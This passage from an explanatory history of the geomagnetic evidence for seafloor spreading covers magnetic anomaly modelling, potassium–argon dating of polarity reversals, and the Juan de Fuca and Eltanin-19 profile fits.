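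Backus also pointed out that, if South America and Africa had drifted apart, the stripes in the South Atlantic should become wider towards the south. On a globe, two continents separate by rotating about a fixed point, and they move faster at greater distances from it, up to a quarter of the way round the globe. The reconstructed rotation of South America away from Africa implied that the sea floor spread faster towards the south, which would make the stripes there wider.

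### From magnetized blocks to a measured profile

Geophysicists need a forward model to compare these predictions with a ship's records. They treat each stripe as a block with a flat top, a flat bottom and vertical sides, and assume it extends indefinitely along the ridge. Vine and Matthews calculated magnetic profiles for such blocks by computer. Later textbooks describe a method that makes the effect of the water easier to see.

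Any profile can be written as a sum of sine waves of different wavelengths. The Fourier transform is the list of these waves, with the size and position of each. For a wave of length λ, the wavenumber is *k* = 2π/λ. The anomaly at the surface is related to the magnetization of the sea floor by

Δ*T*(*k*) = (μ₀/2) *C* *M*(*k*) exp(−|*k*|*z*) [1 − exp(−|*k*|*h*)] exp(*iθ* sgn *k*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

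- Δ*T*(*k*) is the Fourier transform of the magnetic anomaly along a line across the ridge.
- *M*(*k*) is the Fourier transform of the magnetization along the same line, positive for normal polarity and negative for reversed.
- μ₀ is the magnetic constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ tesla metres per ampere.
- *z* is the depth of the top of the magnetized layer below the magnetometer, and *h* is the layer's thickness.
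- *C* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the directions of the magnetization, the Earth's field and the ridge.
- *θ* is an angle, called the skewness, that depends on the same directions. It shifts each wave sideways by a fraction *θ*/360° of its wavelength.
- *i* is the square root of −1, and sgn *k* is +1 for positive *k* and −1 for negative *k*.

The term exp(−|*k*|*z*) follows from Laplace's equation, which the magnetic potential obeys in the source-free space above the magnetized rock. A solution that varies as a sine wave horizontally and vanishes far from its source must fall off exponentially with height, and faster for shorter wavelengths.

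*Marine Magnetic Anomalies*, a chapter of a geodynamics textbook, derives the result for an extremely thin magnetized sheet. The effect of a sheet at depth *s* is proportional to |*k*| exp(−|*k*|*s*), and adding up all the sheets between depths *z* and *z* + *h* gives the two exponential terms in the formula. The chapter measures *k* in cycles per unit length, so it has 2π|*k*| in place of |*k*|. Blakely's formula for a thick layer has the same form and uses the same *k* as here, with the constant written as 2π*C*ₘ, which equals μ₀/2 in SI units.

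### Why narrow stripes disappear

Under 3 km of water, exp(−|*k*|*z*) is about 0.39 for a wavelength of 20 km and about 0.009 for a wavelength of 4 km. The water therefore weakens the shorter wave more than 40 times as much as the longer one. The thickness term partly offsets this difference.

Suppose that normal and reversed stripes of equal width alternate in a layer 0.5 km thick, magnetized at 5 A/m. *Marine Magnetic Anomalies* gives 5–10 A/m for the lavas at the top of the oceanic crust, which are about this thick. One wavelength covers a normal stripe and a reversed one. The strongest sine wave in such a pattern has an amplitude of 4/π times 5 A/m, or about 6.4 A/m, and multiplying this by μ₀/2 gives 4,000 gammas. At the magnetic pole, where *C* is 1, only the depth and thickness terms reduce this further:

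| Stripe width (km) | Wavelength (km) | Depth term | Thickness term | Amplitude at the surface (gammas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.54 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 164 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 227 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.031 | 102 |
| 250 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.006 | 24 |

Stripes 10 km wide produce a difference of about 450 gammas between peak and trough, similar to the anomalies off California. Stripes 2 km wide produce an amplitude of 20 gammas, not much more than the 15 gammas that Mason and Raff estimated as the error of a single reading, and in 5 km of water that amplitude would be less than 1 gamma. The water also rounds off the edges of wide stripes, because a sharp edge consists largely of short waves.

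Vine noted that the anomaly over a block becomes considerably weaker if the block is less than 5 or 6 km wide. A still narrower block may produce no visible anomaly and only weaken that of the block around it. This limits how short a polarity period a ship can detect. At a spreading rate of 1 cm a year, a stripe 5 km wide takes 500,000 years to form, but at 4.5 cm a year it takes only about 110,000. Fast ridges should therefore preserve a more detailed record of the reversals.

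Computation can't recover the lost detail. In principle, dividing the measured anomaly by the terms in the formula gives the magnetization. In the example above, this means multiplying a 20 km wave by about 18 and a 4 km wave by about 205, which also multiplies any measurement errors at those wavelengths. Blakely warns that small random errors can then become large, unrealistic swings in the calculated magnetization. In practice, geophysicists filter out the shortest waves first and accept a less detailed result.

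Very wide stripes also give weak anomalies, because the fields from the top and bottom of a broad, uniformly magnetized sheet almost cancel except near its edges. Between about 120 and 85 million years ago, Earth's magnetic field kept its normal polarity, so the sea floor of that age has no reversal boundaries to produce stripes.

A thin layer gives its strongest response at a wavelength of 2π times the water depth, or about 25 km in an average ocean. At the spreading rates known on Earth, from 10 to 80 km per million years, that wavelength corresponds to polarity changes 0.3 to 2.5 million years apart. *Marine Magnetic Anomalies* treats it as an astonishing coincidence that lava flows on land show reversals at about this rate. If the field had reversed every 10,000 years, a floor moving at 4 cm a year would have stripes 400 m wide, too narrow for any ship at the surface to detect.

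The filter also exposed a difficulty for the hypothesis. Anomalies near the crest of a ridge are usually short and weak, while those farther out on the flanks are longer and stronger. The flanks lie deeper, which accounts for the loss of short waves, but greater depth can't make an anomaly stronger. In 1966 Vine suggested that the field had reversed more often during roughly the past 25 million years and had perhaps also been weaker. The younger stripes would then be narrower, and their anomalies would partly cancel. This fits the formula, but Vine's suggestion needed independent evidence because he had inferred the change in the field partly from the same anomalies he wanted to explain.

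### What a profile leaves undecided

A uniformly magnetized sheet produces no anomaly away from its edges, so adding a constant magnetization to the whole layer does not change the profile measured at the surface. Stripes magnetized at +5 and −5 A/m give the same profile as stripes at +10 and 0 A/m. A magnetic profile alone therefore cannot show that any of the rock is reversed.

Vine and Matthews acknowledged that the crust could instead consist of strongly magnetized blocks next to weakly magnetized ones, all pointing the same way. They considered reversals more plausible because these produce a large contrast without major differences in rock type or unusually magnetic rock. In the example above, the alternative needs rock twice as strongly magnetized. This was a reasonable argument in 1963, but it depended on what geologists thought likely, and the reversed volcano was the only direct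 support from their survey. The widths of the stripes offered a much better test, because stripes caused by alternating strong and weak rock would not be expected to match the history of the Earth's field.

The thickness of the layer is also hard to determine from the profile. For a thin layer, the anomaly depends almost entirely on the thickness multiplied by the magnetization, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it nearly unchanged. Vine and Matthews extended their blocks down to the depth at which they thought the rock reached its Curie temperature, 20 km below sea level under the deep ocean and 11 km under the ridge crest. They regarded the thickness as uncertain by a factor of two and the magnetization by a factor of ten. By 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had placed most of the magnetization in a layer of volcanic rock only 1 or 2 km thick. These changes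 affect the height of the anomalies much more than the positions of the boundaries between stripes, and the hypothesis depends on those positions.

### Latitude and the direction of the ridge

A stripe magnetized along its length is like a very long bar magnet, with poles at its distant ends and almost no field in between. Only the part of the magnetization that points across the ridge or vertically produces an anomaly. This anomaly is so small compared with the Earth's field that only the part of it lying along the Earth's field noticeably changes the reading of a magnetometer that measures total field strength.

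If the rock is magnetized along today's field or directly opposite to it, the direction factor is

*C* = sin² *I* + cos² *I* sin² *β*

where *I* is the inclination of the field and *β* is the angle between the ridge and magnetic north. The skewness depends on how steep the field appears in a vertical slice across the ridge. This apparent inclination, *I*′, is given by tan *I*′ = tan *I* / sin *β*, and *θ* is 180° − 2*I*′. Its sign depends on which direction along the profile counts as positive.

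At the magnetic pole *I*′ is 90° and *θ* is zero, so a normal stripe has a symmetrical peak above it. Where the field is tilted across the stripe, one edge strengthens the total field and the other weakens it, so the anomaly is lopsided. For a ridge running east–west at about 27° north, the inclination is 45° and *θ* is 90°. Each normal stripe produces a peak near its southern edge and an equal trough near its northern edge. At the magnetic equator *θ* is 180°, so a normal stripe has a trough above it instead of a peak.

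The directions that Vine and Matthews used for their three models give the following values:

| Location | Inclination *I* | Angle *β* | *C* | *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east Pacific | 60° | 17° | 0.77 | 19° |
| Mid-Atlantic Ridge, North Atlantic | 65° | 30° | 0.87 | 26° |
| Carlsberg Ridge | −6° | 46° | 0.52 | 197° |
| North–south ridge at the magnetic equator | 0° | 0° | 0 | undefined |

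In the Pacific and North Atlantic, the magnetic anomalies are only slightly lopsided. Over the Carlsberg Ridge they are almost upside down, so normally magnetized rock there lies beneath a trough in the magnetic profile.

Because of skewness, the anomaly profile may be asymmetrical even when the stripes are perfectly symmetrical about a ridge. If *θ* is 90°, one half of the profile is the mirror image of the other turned upside down. For this reason Vine predicted symmetrical anomalies only for "many latitudes and orientations". Geophysicists can remove the effect by shifting each wave back by *θ*, which gives the profile that the same stripes would produce at the magnetic pole. But they need to know where the rock became magnetized, because it keeps its original direction of magnetization even if the plate has since moved to another latitude.

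A ridge that runs exactly along magnetic north has symmetrical anomalies at any latitude where they are visible, because the field does not tilt to either side of it. The anomalies weaken towards the magnetic equator, however, because *C* for such a ridge is sin² *I*. If the Carlsberg Ridge ran north–south, *C* would be 0.011 and its anomalies would be about a fiftieth of their actual strength. At the magnetic equator they would disappear, because the field there is horizontal and magnetizes the stripes along their length.

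Vine therefore expected anomalies close to zero over the ridge in the equatorial Atlantic. A ship there would record mainly the effects of sea-floor relief and minor variations in the rock, which helped to explain why Vacquier had found no bands parallel to the ridge. A later global map of identified stripes has no data for the equatorial Atlantic or Pacific, where the ridges run north–south, and *Marine Magnetic Anomalies* gives the same reason for these gaps.

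## How were the reversals of the Earth's field dated?

Checking the predicted widths of the stripes required dates for the reversals that did not come from the sea floor. Geologists got these dates from lavas on land, which record the field's polarity and, once solid, accumulate argon from the decay of radioactive potassium, so their age can be measured. With the polarity and age of enough young lavas, geologists could list the periods of normal and reversed polarity. According to Cox, Dalrymple and Doell (1968), in *Изменения полярности магнитного поля Земли*, the Russian translation of their *Scientific American* article, fossils could not be used to put rocks from the last few million years in order because plants and animals evolve and migrate too slowly.

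Two competing groups did most of the work. Cox and Doell began work at the Geological Survey in Menlo Park, California, in 1959, and Brent Dalrymple, a specialist in dating young rocks, joined them in early 1963. The other group was at the Australian National University in Canberra, where Ian McDougall dated the rocks.

### The potassium–argon clock

About 0.0117 per cent of natural potassium is potassium-40, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 1.25 billion years. Roughly a tenth of its decays produce argon-40 and the rest produce calcium-40. Argon is an unreactive gas that escapes from molten lava, but the crystals in solid lava trap it.

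Let *K* be the number of potassium-40 atoms in a sample today, *t* its age and λ the fraction of these atoms that decays each year. The number that has decayed since the lava solidified is *K*(e^(λ*t*) − 1). If λₑ is the rate of decay to argon alone, a fraction λₑ/λ of those atoms became argon-40. The number of argon atoms, *A*, is therefore (λₑ/λ)*K*(e^(λ*t*) − 1), and solving for the age gives

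*t* = (1/λ) ln[1 + (λ/λₑ)(*A*/*K*)]

The modern values are λ = 5.543 × 10⁻¹⁰ and λₑ = 0.581 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Ten grams of basalt containing 1 per cent potassium has about 1.80 × 10¹⁷ atoms of potassium-40. If the laboratory finds 7.3 × 10¹² atoms of argon-40 from decay, *A*/*K* is 4.06 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by λ/λₑ, which is 9.54, gives 3.87 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to an age of 0.70 million years.

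Laboratories measure the potassium by ordinary chemical analysis. The argon is much harder to measure, because a 10-gram sample of million-year-old basalt typically contains only about a billionth of a gram. Air also contains argon-40, and some of it gets into the rock and the apparatus. Air has one atom of argon-36 for every 295.5 atoms of argon-40, while the decay of potassium produces no argon-36. The laboratory measures the argon-36 with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. It then multiplies the number of argon-36 atoms by 295.5 to find how much argon-40 came from air, and subtracts that from the total argon-40.

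This subtraction magnifies errors. If 80 per cent of the argon-40 came from the air, a 1 per cent error in the correction changes the remainder by 4 per cent. The problem is worst for young rocks, which have had the least time to produce argon of their own. When McDougall collected lavas from the Hawaiian Islands in 1961, it was not obvious that he could date them. McDougall (2013), in *Retrospective on the plate tectonic revolution focusing on K/Ar dating*, recalls that they contained much less atmospheric argon than he had expected.

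### How the error limits the timescale

In the 1960s, the measured ages of young lavas typically had an error of about 5 per cent. That is 50,000 years for a lava 1 million years old, 250,000 years at 5 million and 500,000 years at 10 million. The shortest polarity periods that geologists had identified by 1966 lasted around 100,000 years, so for lavas older than about 2 million years, the error in a single age was longer than these periods.

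Such a period can still show up if it is isolated. If a reversed lava dates to the middle of a million-year normal period, it is about 500,000 years from either end, and a dating error of 150,000 years is unlikely to explain it. But where several short periods follow one another, errors of this size can put the lavas in the wrong order. Dating more lavas reduces the random part of the error, but not any bias common to all the ages. The lava timescale of 1966 went back only about 3.6 million years and contained nine reversals.

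### Measuring a lava's polarity

Cox and his colleagues sampled a lava flow by drilling short cylinders of undisturbed rock with a hollow diamond bit. They recorded each cylinder's orientation relative to the horizontal and true north before removing it. In the laboratory, they spun the cylinder beside a coil, and its magnetism induced a voltage in the coil. They compared the size and timing of this voltage with the signal from a reference magnet to find the strength and direction of the rock's magnetization.

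They tested this on lavas that erupted in Hawaii in 1907, 1935 and 1955, taking five to eight cylinders from each flow. The average directions agreed with the known field to within a few degrees, which is more than accurate enough to distinguish two polarities that differ by 180°.

A lava can also pick up magnetism long after it cools, for example from a lightning strike. To remove this later magnetism, the researchers tumbled each sample in a rapidly alternating field and slowly reduced the field to zero. This scrambles the weakly held magnetism but leaves the strongly held part from the original cooling. In most lavas, the original magnetism was about as stable as that of the best permanent magnets.

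Cox and colleagues found normal polarity in all 107 Hawaiian flows they sampled, most of them from the last half million years or so. A wider collection of 229 flows up to 3 million years old, from Alaska, the western United States, Hawaii and the Galápagos, fell into two groups, normal and reversed. Very few had directions in between, which suggests that the field reverses quickly compared with the time it spends in either polarity.

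### Rocks that reverse their own magnetism

The Haruna dacite is a lava that reverses its own magnetism. John Graham, of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, thought self-reversal might explain reversed rocks generally, because he had found both polarities in rocks that formed at the same time. He asked the French physicist Louis Néel whether it was possible, and Néel proposed four mechanisms. A researcher at the Philips laboratory in the Netherlands then made an artificial compound that reversed itself. If every reversed rock had reversed its own magnetism, lavas would provide no evidence that the Earth's field had ever reversed.

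To check for self-reversal, researchers heated many hundreds of reversed rock samples, let them cool in a known field and recorded which way they became magnetized. Less than 1 per cent reversed themselves. But rocks that passed this test might still have reversed themselves in nature, because the experiment could not reproduce geological time. John Verhoogen, who had supervised Cox's doctorate at Berkeley, calculated that in some impure iron oxides the atoms would slowly rearrange and reverse the magnetization after 100,000 to 1,000,000 years.

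Other researchers looked for a mineral difference between normal and reversed lavas. The same chemical processes operate everywhere, so if minerals caused the reversals, reversed rocks all over the world should share some mineral feature. Patrick Blackett in London and Rodney Wilson in Liverpool pursued this most actively. Wilson found a correlation between minerals and polarity in some series of lavas but not in others. Cox and his colleagues also occasionally found one within a single area, which they plausibly attributed to the timing of eruptions. Volcanoes often erupt in bursts separated by long pauses, during which the composition of the lava can change and the field may also reverse.

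The age of the lavas offered a much better test. Self-reversal depends on what a rock is made of, whereas a reversal of the Earth's field affects every lava that cools while the field is reversed. If the field had reversed, lavas of the same age should have the same polarity wherever they erupted and whatever minerals they contained. The Japanese geophysicist Motonori Matuyama had noticed this pattern locally in 1929. The reversed lavas he studied were all from the early Pleistocene, about a million years ago, and the younger ones were normal.

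Cox, Doell and Dalrymple (1963), in *Geomagnetic polarity epochs*, reported ten new results from lavas in the Sierra Nevada of California, all 3.1 million years old or younger. Heating experiments and mineral studies did not explain the two polarities, but every available radiometric age was consistent with reversals of the field. McDougall and Tarling (1963), in *Dating of Polarity Zones in the Hawaiian Islands*, reported that polarity also depended on age in Hawaiian lavas that McDougall had dated and Don Tarling had measured for polarity. McDougall and Wensink (1966), in *Paleomagnetism and geochronology of the Pliocene-Pleistocene lavas in Iceland*, added five dated basalts from north-eastern Iceland, which fitted the same sequence.

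If minerals instead determined the polarity, and either result was equally likely, the chance that 20 unrelated lavas of the same age would all agree would be about 1 in 500,000. Lavas from one volcano may share the same minerals, so agreement between distant volcanoes was much stronger evidence than agreement among extra samples from one place.

The agreement was not perfect. In *The Road to Jaramillo*, a short account based on Glen's 1982 history of the same name, Swetnam (2024) notes that the 1964 chart had lavas of both polarities at about the same dates, and attributes this to errors in the potassium–argon ages. Dating error is a good explanation near a change of polarity but a less convincing one elsewhere, and some of the misfits turned out to belong to short polarity periods that nobody had yet recognized.

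### Three years of revisions

The Menlo Park group (Cox, Doell and Dalrymple) published its first timescale in 1963, in *Geomagnetic polarity epochs and pleistocene geochronometry*. The historian Henry Frankel writes in *Cox, Allan Verne* that both groups initially assumed that the field reversed at regular intervals. The Sierra Nevada results of October 1963 already fitted that assumption badly. The present normal period and the reversed one before it had each lasted 0.9 to 1.0 million years, but the normal period before those was at least 25 per cent longer.

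In *Reversals of the earth's magnetic field*, published in June 1964, Cox, Doell and Dalrymple (1964) gave up the idea that the field reversed at regular intervals. They distinguished long "epochs", which lasted 0.9 to 1.4 million years, from short "events" about a tenth as long. They named the epochs after scientists who had studied the Earth's magnetism. The present normal epoch became the Brunhes, after Bernard Brunhes, who had found reversed lavas in France in 1906. The reversed Matuyama epoch came before it, and the normal Gauss came before the Matuyama. They named the events after the places the rocks came from. The Olduvai, a normal event in the Matuyama, is named after Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, and the Mammoth is a reversed event in the Gauss.

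| Version | Start of the present normal epoch | Length of the reversed epoch before it | Short events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 0.9–1.0 million years ago | 0.9–1.0 million years | none |
| June 1964 | 0.9–1.0 million years ago | 1.4 million years | Olduvai, Mammoth |
| May 1966 | 0.7 million years ago | about 1.7 million years | Jaramillo, Olduvai, Mammoth |

The irregular intervals between reversals made the timescale more useful for the sea floor, because regular reversals would have produced stripes of equal width at a steadily spreading ridge.

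Progress depended partly on equipment. The group had to borrow time on other laboratories' instruments until August 1964, when its own mass spectrometer began working. Cox, Doell and Dalrymple had a $120,000 grant from the National Science Foundation, but the Survey let them build the spectrometer only after they threatened to resign.

### The Jaramillo event

In 1964 Doell and Dalrymple went back to the Valles Caldera, a large volcanic crater in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Earlier work had shown that it contained many lavas from roughly the last million years. Doell and Dalrymple (1966), in *Geomagnetic polarity epochs*, used rocks from six domes of rhyolite, a lava rich in silica. Frankel gives the ages on which their conclusion rested:

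| Age (million years) | Polarity |
|---|---|
| 0.71–0.73 (three samples) | reversed |
| 0.88 | intermediate |
| 0.89 | normal |

The existing timescale put the last reversal about a million years ago, so all of these rocks should have been normal. Doell and Dalrymple moved the start of the Brunhes epoch to 0.7 million years ago and put a short normal event within the Matuyama, ending about 0.89 million years ago. They named the event after Jaramillo Creek, which runs near the domes. They could have kept the old date and added a short reversed event to the Brunhes, which would have given the same order of polarities, but they thought their version would be more useful for correlating layers of rock.

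Two rocks are weak evidence for a worldwide event. With a 5 per cent error in each age, the gap between 0.73 and 0.89 million years is nearly three times the uncertainty in the difference, so the normal rock was probably older than the reversed ones. But a single self-reversing dome would have produced the same result. The Canberra group removed much of this doubt when it independently found three normally magnetized samples, all 1.01 million years old, among lavas in Victoria, Australia. These samples also dated the start of the event. Together, the two groups' figures imply that it lasted about 120,000 years, though the dating error makes this a rough estimate.

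### Polarity in deep-sea mud

Lavas erupt irregularly, so geologists had to date each one to find its place in the sequence. Mud on the deep-sea floor builds up more or less continuously, with the youngest layer on top. Tiny grains of magnetite in the mud line up with the Earth's field as they settle, and later layers hold them in place. Geologists could drive a long tube into the floor and bring up a core that showed the order of the polarities without any dating.

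Opdyke, Glass and colleagues (1966), in *Paleomagnetic Study of Antarctic Deep-Sea Cores*, measured the inclination and strength of magnetization in about 650 samples from seven cores. A coring tube can twist as it sinks, so the core's compass orientation is usually unknown. This matters little near Antarctica, where the field is steep enough for inclination alone to show the polarity. At 65° south, the formula for magnetic latitude gives an inclination of 77°, pointing up when the field is normal and down when it is reversed. At the equator, where the field is horizontal, inclination could not distinguish the polarities.

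Most of the samples they tested had some unstable magnetization, which a moderate alternating field removed. They cleaned every sample from two of the cores this way, and the average inclination then agreed well with the inclination expected at that latitude. The magnetization also weakened where the polarity changed. This would happen if the main field fades to nothing and then builds up in the opposite direction, but it is hard to explain if parts of the core were simply disturbed or upside down.

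If sediment accumulates at a steady rate *s*, a layer at depth *d* has an age of

*t* = *d*/*s*

Opdyke and colleagues used the lava dates to calculate how fast the sediment accumulated, and found rates from 1.1 to about 8.0 mm per thousand years. At 1.1 mm, the reversal 0.7 million years ago lies 77 cm down, and at 8 mm it lies 5.6 m down. An event of 100,000 years occupies 80 cm of the fastest core but only 11 cm of the slowest, where it is easy to miss between samples. Swetnam notes that the Jaramillo event is missing from some of the cores and the Olduvai from others, but comparing several cores recovers both.

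The sequence of reversals in the cores matched the one from the lavas. One core had a continuous record going back about 3.5 million years. Vine called the result "striking independent confirmation" of the timescale and credited Opdyke and colleagues with an independent discovery of the Jaramillo event. The match would have been hard to force, because the top of a core dates from close to the present day, so the count has to start with the Brunhes epoch.

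Fossils provided a further check. Opdyke and colleagues divided the cores into four zones by the disappearance of species of radiolarians, microscopic organisms with silica skeletons. The zone boundaries always fell in the same positions relative to the reversals, even though the cores had accumulated at different rates. If chemical changes in the mud had altered its magnetism, they would not be expected to occur next to the same extinctions every time. *Geomagnetic Polarity Change and Faunal Extinction in the Southern Ocean* (1967) extended the comparison to nine cores in which researchers had already located one of the extinctions independently.

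### How independent were the two records?

The lava and core records both depend on the assumption that the magnetism still has its original polarity. Lava becomes magnetized as it cools, whereas the magnetite in the mud was already magnetic when it settled. A fault in how certain minerals become magnetized as they cool therefore could not have produced the same sequence in both records.

The potassium–argon method assumes that the lava had no argon when it solidified and lost none afterwards. The order of polarities in a core depends instead on the mud having stayed in order, without large gaps or disturbance by burrowing animals. Turning depths into ages between two dated levels also requires assuming that sediment accumulated steadily there.

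Opdyke and colleagues took the dates of the reversals from the lavas, so the cores did not provide independent ages in years. Any general error in the potassium–argon ages would have passed into the core dates. The ages of the fossil boundaries agreed with earlier estimates, but those estimates were also extrapolated from radiometric dates. The cores were strong evidence for the order of the polarity intervals but weaker evidence for their relative lengths.

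Both records could miss very short events. Cox later modelled the main field as rising and falling in strength, with a 5 per cent chance of reversing on each cycle. The model produces many short intervals, and he concluded that events shorter than 50,000 years remained undiscovered within the last 10 million years. These gaps did not seriously affect tests of seafloor spreading, because even at a fast ridge such short events would leave stripes too narrow for a ship to detect clearly.

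An error common to all the ages would not invalidate the test either. The last reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, according to the National Institute of Polar Research's *An improved age for Earth's latest magnetic field reversal using radiometric dating* (2015), so the age given in 1966 was about a tenth too low. If every age had been too low by the same proportion, the calculated spreading rates would have been about a tenth too high, but the stripes would have fitted just as well.

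## How well did predicted profiles match the measured ones?

With dated reversals, geophysicists could start from the spreading hypothesis and calculate what a ship ought to record. They chose a spreading rate, placed the boundaries between normal and reversed blocks at the distances it implied, calculated the anomaly profile and compared it with a measured one. But in 1963 it was not clear where to try this. In December 1966 Vine looked back at the hypothesis that he and Matthews had published and listed three "rather awkward points" that it had left unexplained:

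- The bands in the north-east Pacific did not seem to run parallel to any ridge, past or present.
- Researchers could match the Pacific bands by eye between widely spaced profiles, but over ridge crests they could match only the central anomaly.
- The short, weak anomalies near a crest gave way to longer, stronger ones on the flanks, where the deeper water should have made them weaker.

The aerial survey of part of the Reykjanes Ridge found bands parallel to the central anomaly on both sides of the crest, which answered the second point. Vine also suggested why single crossings had missed them elsewhere. Many small faults probably cut the ridges of the Atlantic and Indian oceans, which would obscure the symmetry on a randomly chosen track. Answering the first point required a ridge that nobody had yet recognized.

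### A ridge among the Pacific bands

In 1965 Tuzo Wilson identified a ridge with symmetrical magnetic bands, now called the Juan de Fuca Ridge. He had recently described the transform fault, which connects the ends of two pieces of spreading ridge and takes up the sliding between them. From the faults and earthquakes off the west coast of North America, he inferred that a short piece of active ridge lay south-west of Vancouver Island. He turned to the *Pioneer* map only after making this inference, and found that the bands ran parallel to the supposed ridge and were symmetrical about it. The University of Hawaii's *Juan de Fuca* credits Vine with matching the bands across the ridge, though Vine himself credited Wilson with describing the symmetry.

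The map contained other short ridges. Wilson added the Gorda Ridge, farther south, after suggestions from Mason and Hess. When Vine coloured the bands by age, a third ridge, the Explorer Ridge, appeared in the north.

These ridges did not account for the long north–south bands off California. Vine proposed that the bands had formed at a northern continuation of the East Pacific Rise, the main ridge of the Pacific, and that North America had since drifted west over its crest. His reconstruction placed the crest beneath Utah and Arizona. This explained why the bands had no ridge beside them, but it also meant that nobody could check whether they were symmetrical.

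### The first fit

Vine and Wilson tested the hypothesis at the Juan de Fuca Ridge in October 1965. They had the 1964 lava timescale, with long periods ending 1.0, 2.5 and 3.4 million years ago, the Olduvai event at about 1.9 million years and possibly the Mammoth event at 3 million. They first calculated profiles for ridges spreading steadily at 1 and 2 cm a year.

For the Juan de Fuca Ridge, they worked backwards from the measurements. They assumed that the steepest gradients on the magnetic map marked the boundaries between normal and reversed rock, and drew blocks to fit. The resulting curve agreed well with the measured profile, but this was weak evidence because they had taken the boundaries from the measurements. They acknowledged that once they assumed normal and reversed strips, the model could fit any existing idea of a ridge's structure.

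The dates of the known magnetic reversals provided the main test. Vine and Wilson assigned these dates to the boundaries between stripes and calculated how fast the sea floor must have moved. The average was 1.5 cm a year on each side of the ridge, but the speed varied erratically. This did not trouble them much, because they hardly expected a ridge to spread at a constant speed.

The problem was a pair of narrow peaks, one on each side of the central anomaly. Only one short normal event in the 1964 timescale, the Olduvai, could account for them. In Vine's later model, the central stripe ends about 20 km from the axis and the narrow stripe lies at about 27 km. With the 1964 dates, the sea floor would have moved 7 km in 0.9 million years, at less than 0.8 cm a year, and then 20 km in the last million years, at 2 cm a year.

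The discovery of the Jaramillo event removed this difficulty. The narrow peaks now had a source about 0.9 million years old, and the estimated date of the last reversal had moved from 1.0 to 0.7 million years ago. When Vine repeated the comparison with the new dates, the calculated spreading rate was much steadier and nearly twice as high, at 2.9 cm a year.

Vine admitted that he and Wilson had missed a chance to predict a short normal event shortly before the last reversal. Plates are so massive that their speed should not change abruptly. If the two men had insisted on a steady spreading rate, they could have inferred the event from the narrow peaks, which would have had no counterpart in the timescale. According to Swetnam, researchers at Lamont did infer such an event from their ships' records, but while preparing to publish, they learned that the Menlo Park group had already found it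 in lava and named it. Their unpublished inference is less convincing than a published prediction would have been. Still, the correction to the timescale came from volcanic domes in New Mexico, and Doell and Dalrymple had not adjusted their dates to suit the sea floor.

The short record at the Juan de Fuca Ridge left room for doubt. Malinverno writes in *Walter Pitman, magnetic anomalies, seafloor spreading, and the geologic time scale* that the symmetry there extends about 100 km from the axis. Vine and Wilson showed three profiles spaced 45 km apart along the ridge. Two matched well, but the third matched less closely.

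### Eltanin-19

A much longer record came from the *Eltanin*, a military ship converted for research around Antarctica. In 1965 it repeatedly crossed the South Pacific between New Zealand and Chile, towing a proton magnetometer. Walter Pitman, a graduate student at Lamont, sailed on the ship's twentieth voyage and afterwards processed the data from the nineteenth, twentieth and twenty-first. *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics* (Morford, 2016) describes him looking through the computer's plots late one night and noticing that the profile from the nineteenth voyage was symmetrical about the ridge. He and his supervisor, James Heirtzler, presented the profile to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966.

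In *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, Pitman and Heirtzler (1966) published four profiles between about 40° and 55° south. The ship had not always crossed the ridge at a right angle, so they projected each track onto a line perpendicular to the axis. They then numbered the prominent anomalies outward from the crest, 1 to 4 on one side and 1′ to 4′ on the other, and looked for each one on all four profiles.

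Most of the anomalies were easy to find, even though the tracks were hundreds of kilometres apart. The exceptions were anomalies 3′ and 4′ on the two northernmost crossings, where another ridge, the Chile Rise, joins from the east and may have disturbed the pattern. The anomalies were also irregular near 47° south, where the ridge bends. Pitman and Heirtzler expected a closer survey to reveal faults there, like those off California.

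The profile from the nineteenth voyage, known as Eltanin-19, was the clearest. Pitman and Heirtzler printed it below its own mirror image, and the two curves agreed in fine detail out to about 500 km from the axis. Even anomalies of less than 50 gammas had counterparts on the other side of the axis. The daily change in the Earth's field could cause an anomaly that small on a single track. But a ship at 10 knots takes more than two days to cover 1,000 km, and changes over that time would not repeat in reverse order after it passed the crest.

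The location was also favourable. In Pitman and Heirtzler's model, the field is inclined at 60° and the ridge runs within 16° of magnetic north, so the skewness formula gives about 18°, much the same as off California. At that angle, symmetrical stripes produce a nearly symmetrical profile. The fast spreading also made the stripes wide enough to show clearly through several kilometres of water.

### From the dated reversals to 10 million years

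Pitman and Heirtzler built their model in two stages, starting with the part of the record already dated from lavas. The central anomaly and the next four on each side corresponded to the five periods of normal polarity in the last 3.4 million years. The positions of these anomalies matched the dates of the periods if the sea floor had moved away from the axis at a single speed of 4.5 cm a year.

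They then extended the model to the edges of the profile, placing normal and reversed blocks wherever they were needed to match the remaining anomalies. The tops of the blocks followed the average depth of the sea floor. Each block was 2 km thick and magnetized at 5 A/m, except that the central block had twice that magnetization because the calculated central anomaly was otherwise too small. Doubling the central block's thickness instead would have had essentially the same effect, but the block would then have had to thin as it moved away from the axis.

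Vine and Matthews had suggested in 1963 that younger lava of mixed polarity weakened the outer blocks, but Pitman and Heirtzler wrote that the reason for the stronger central block was not yet clear. Near the ends of the profile, the measured anomalies had the right shape but were smaller than the calculated ones. The rock there might have been thinner or chemically altered, or its magnetization might have decayed. These adjustments and misfits concern the size of the anomalies and have little effect on the positions of the boundaries between blocks.

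Assuming that the ridge had always spread at 4.5 cm a year, Pitman and Heirtzler converted the positions of all the blocks into dates. The result was a list of 18 periods of normal polarity in the last 10 million years. A boundary's distance from the axis is its age multiplied by the spreading rate. The last reversal, 0.70 million years ago, therefore lies 31.5 km from the axis at 4.5 cm a year. At 1 cm a year, the rate at the Reykjanes Ridge, it lies 7 km from the axis. The central stripe is 63 km wide at the first ridge and 14 km wide at the second. The same calculation gives the positions of other normal stripes in the list:

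| Normal polarity (million years ago) | Period | Distance from axis at 4.5 cm a year (km) | Distance from axis at 1 cm a year (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.70 | Brunhes | 0–31.5 | 0–7 |
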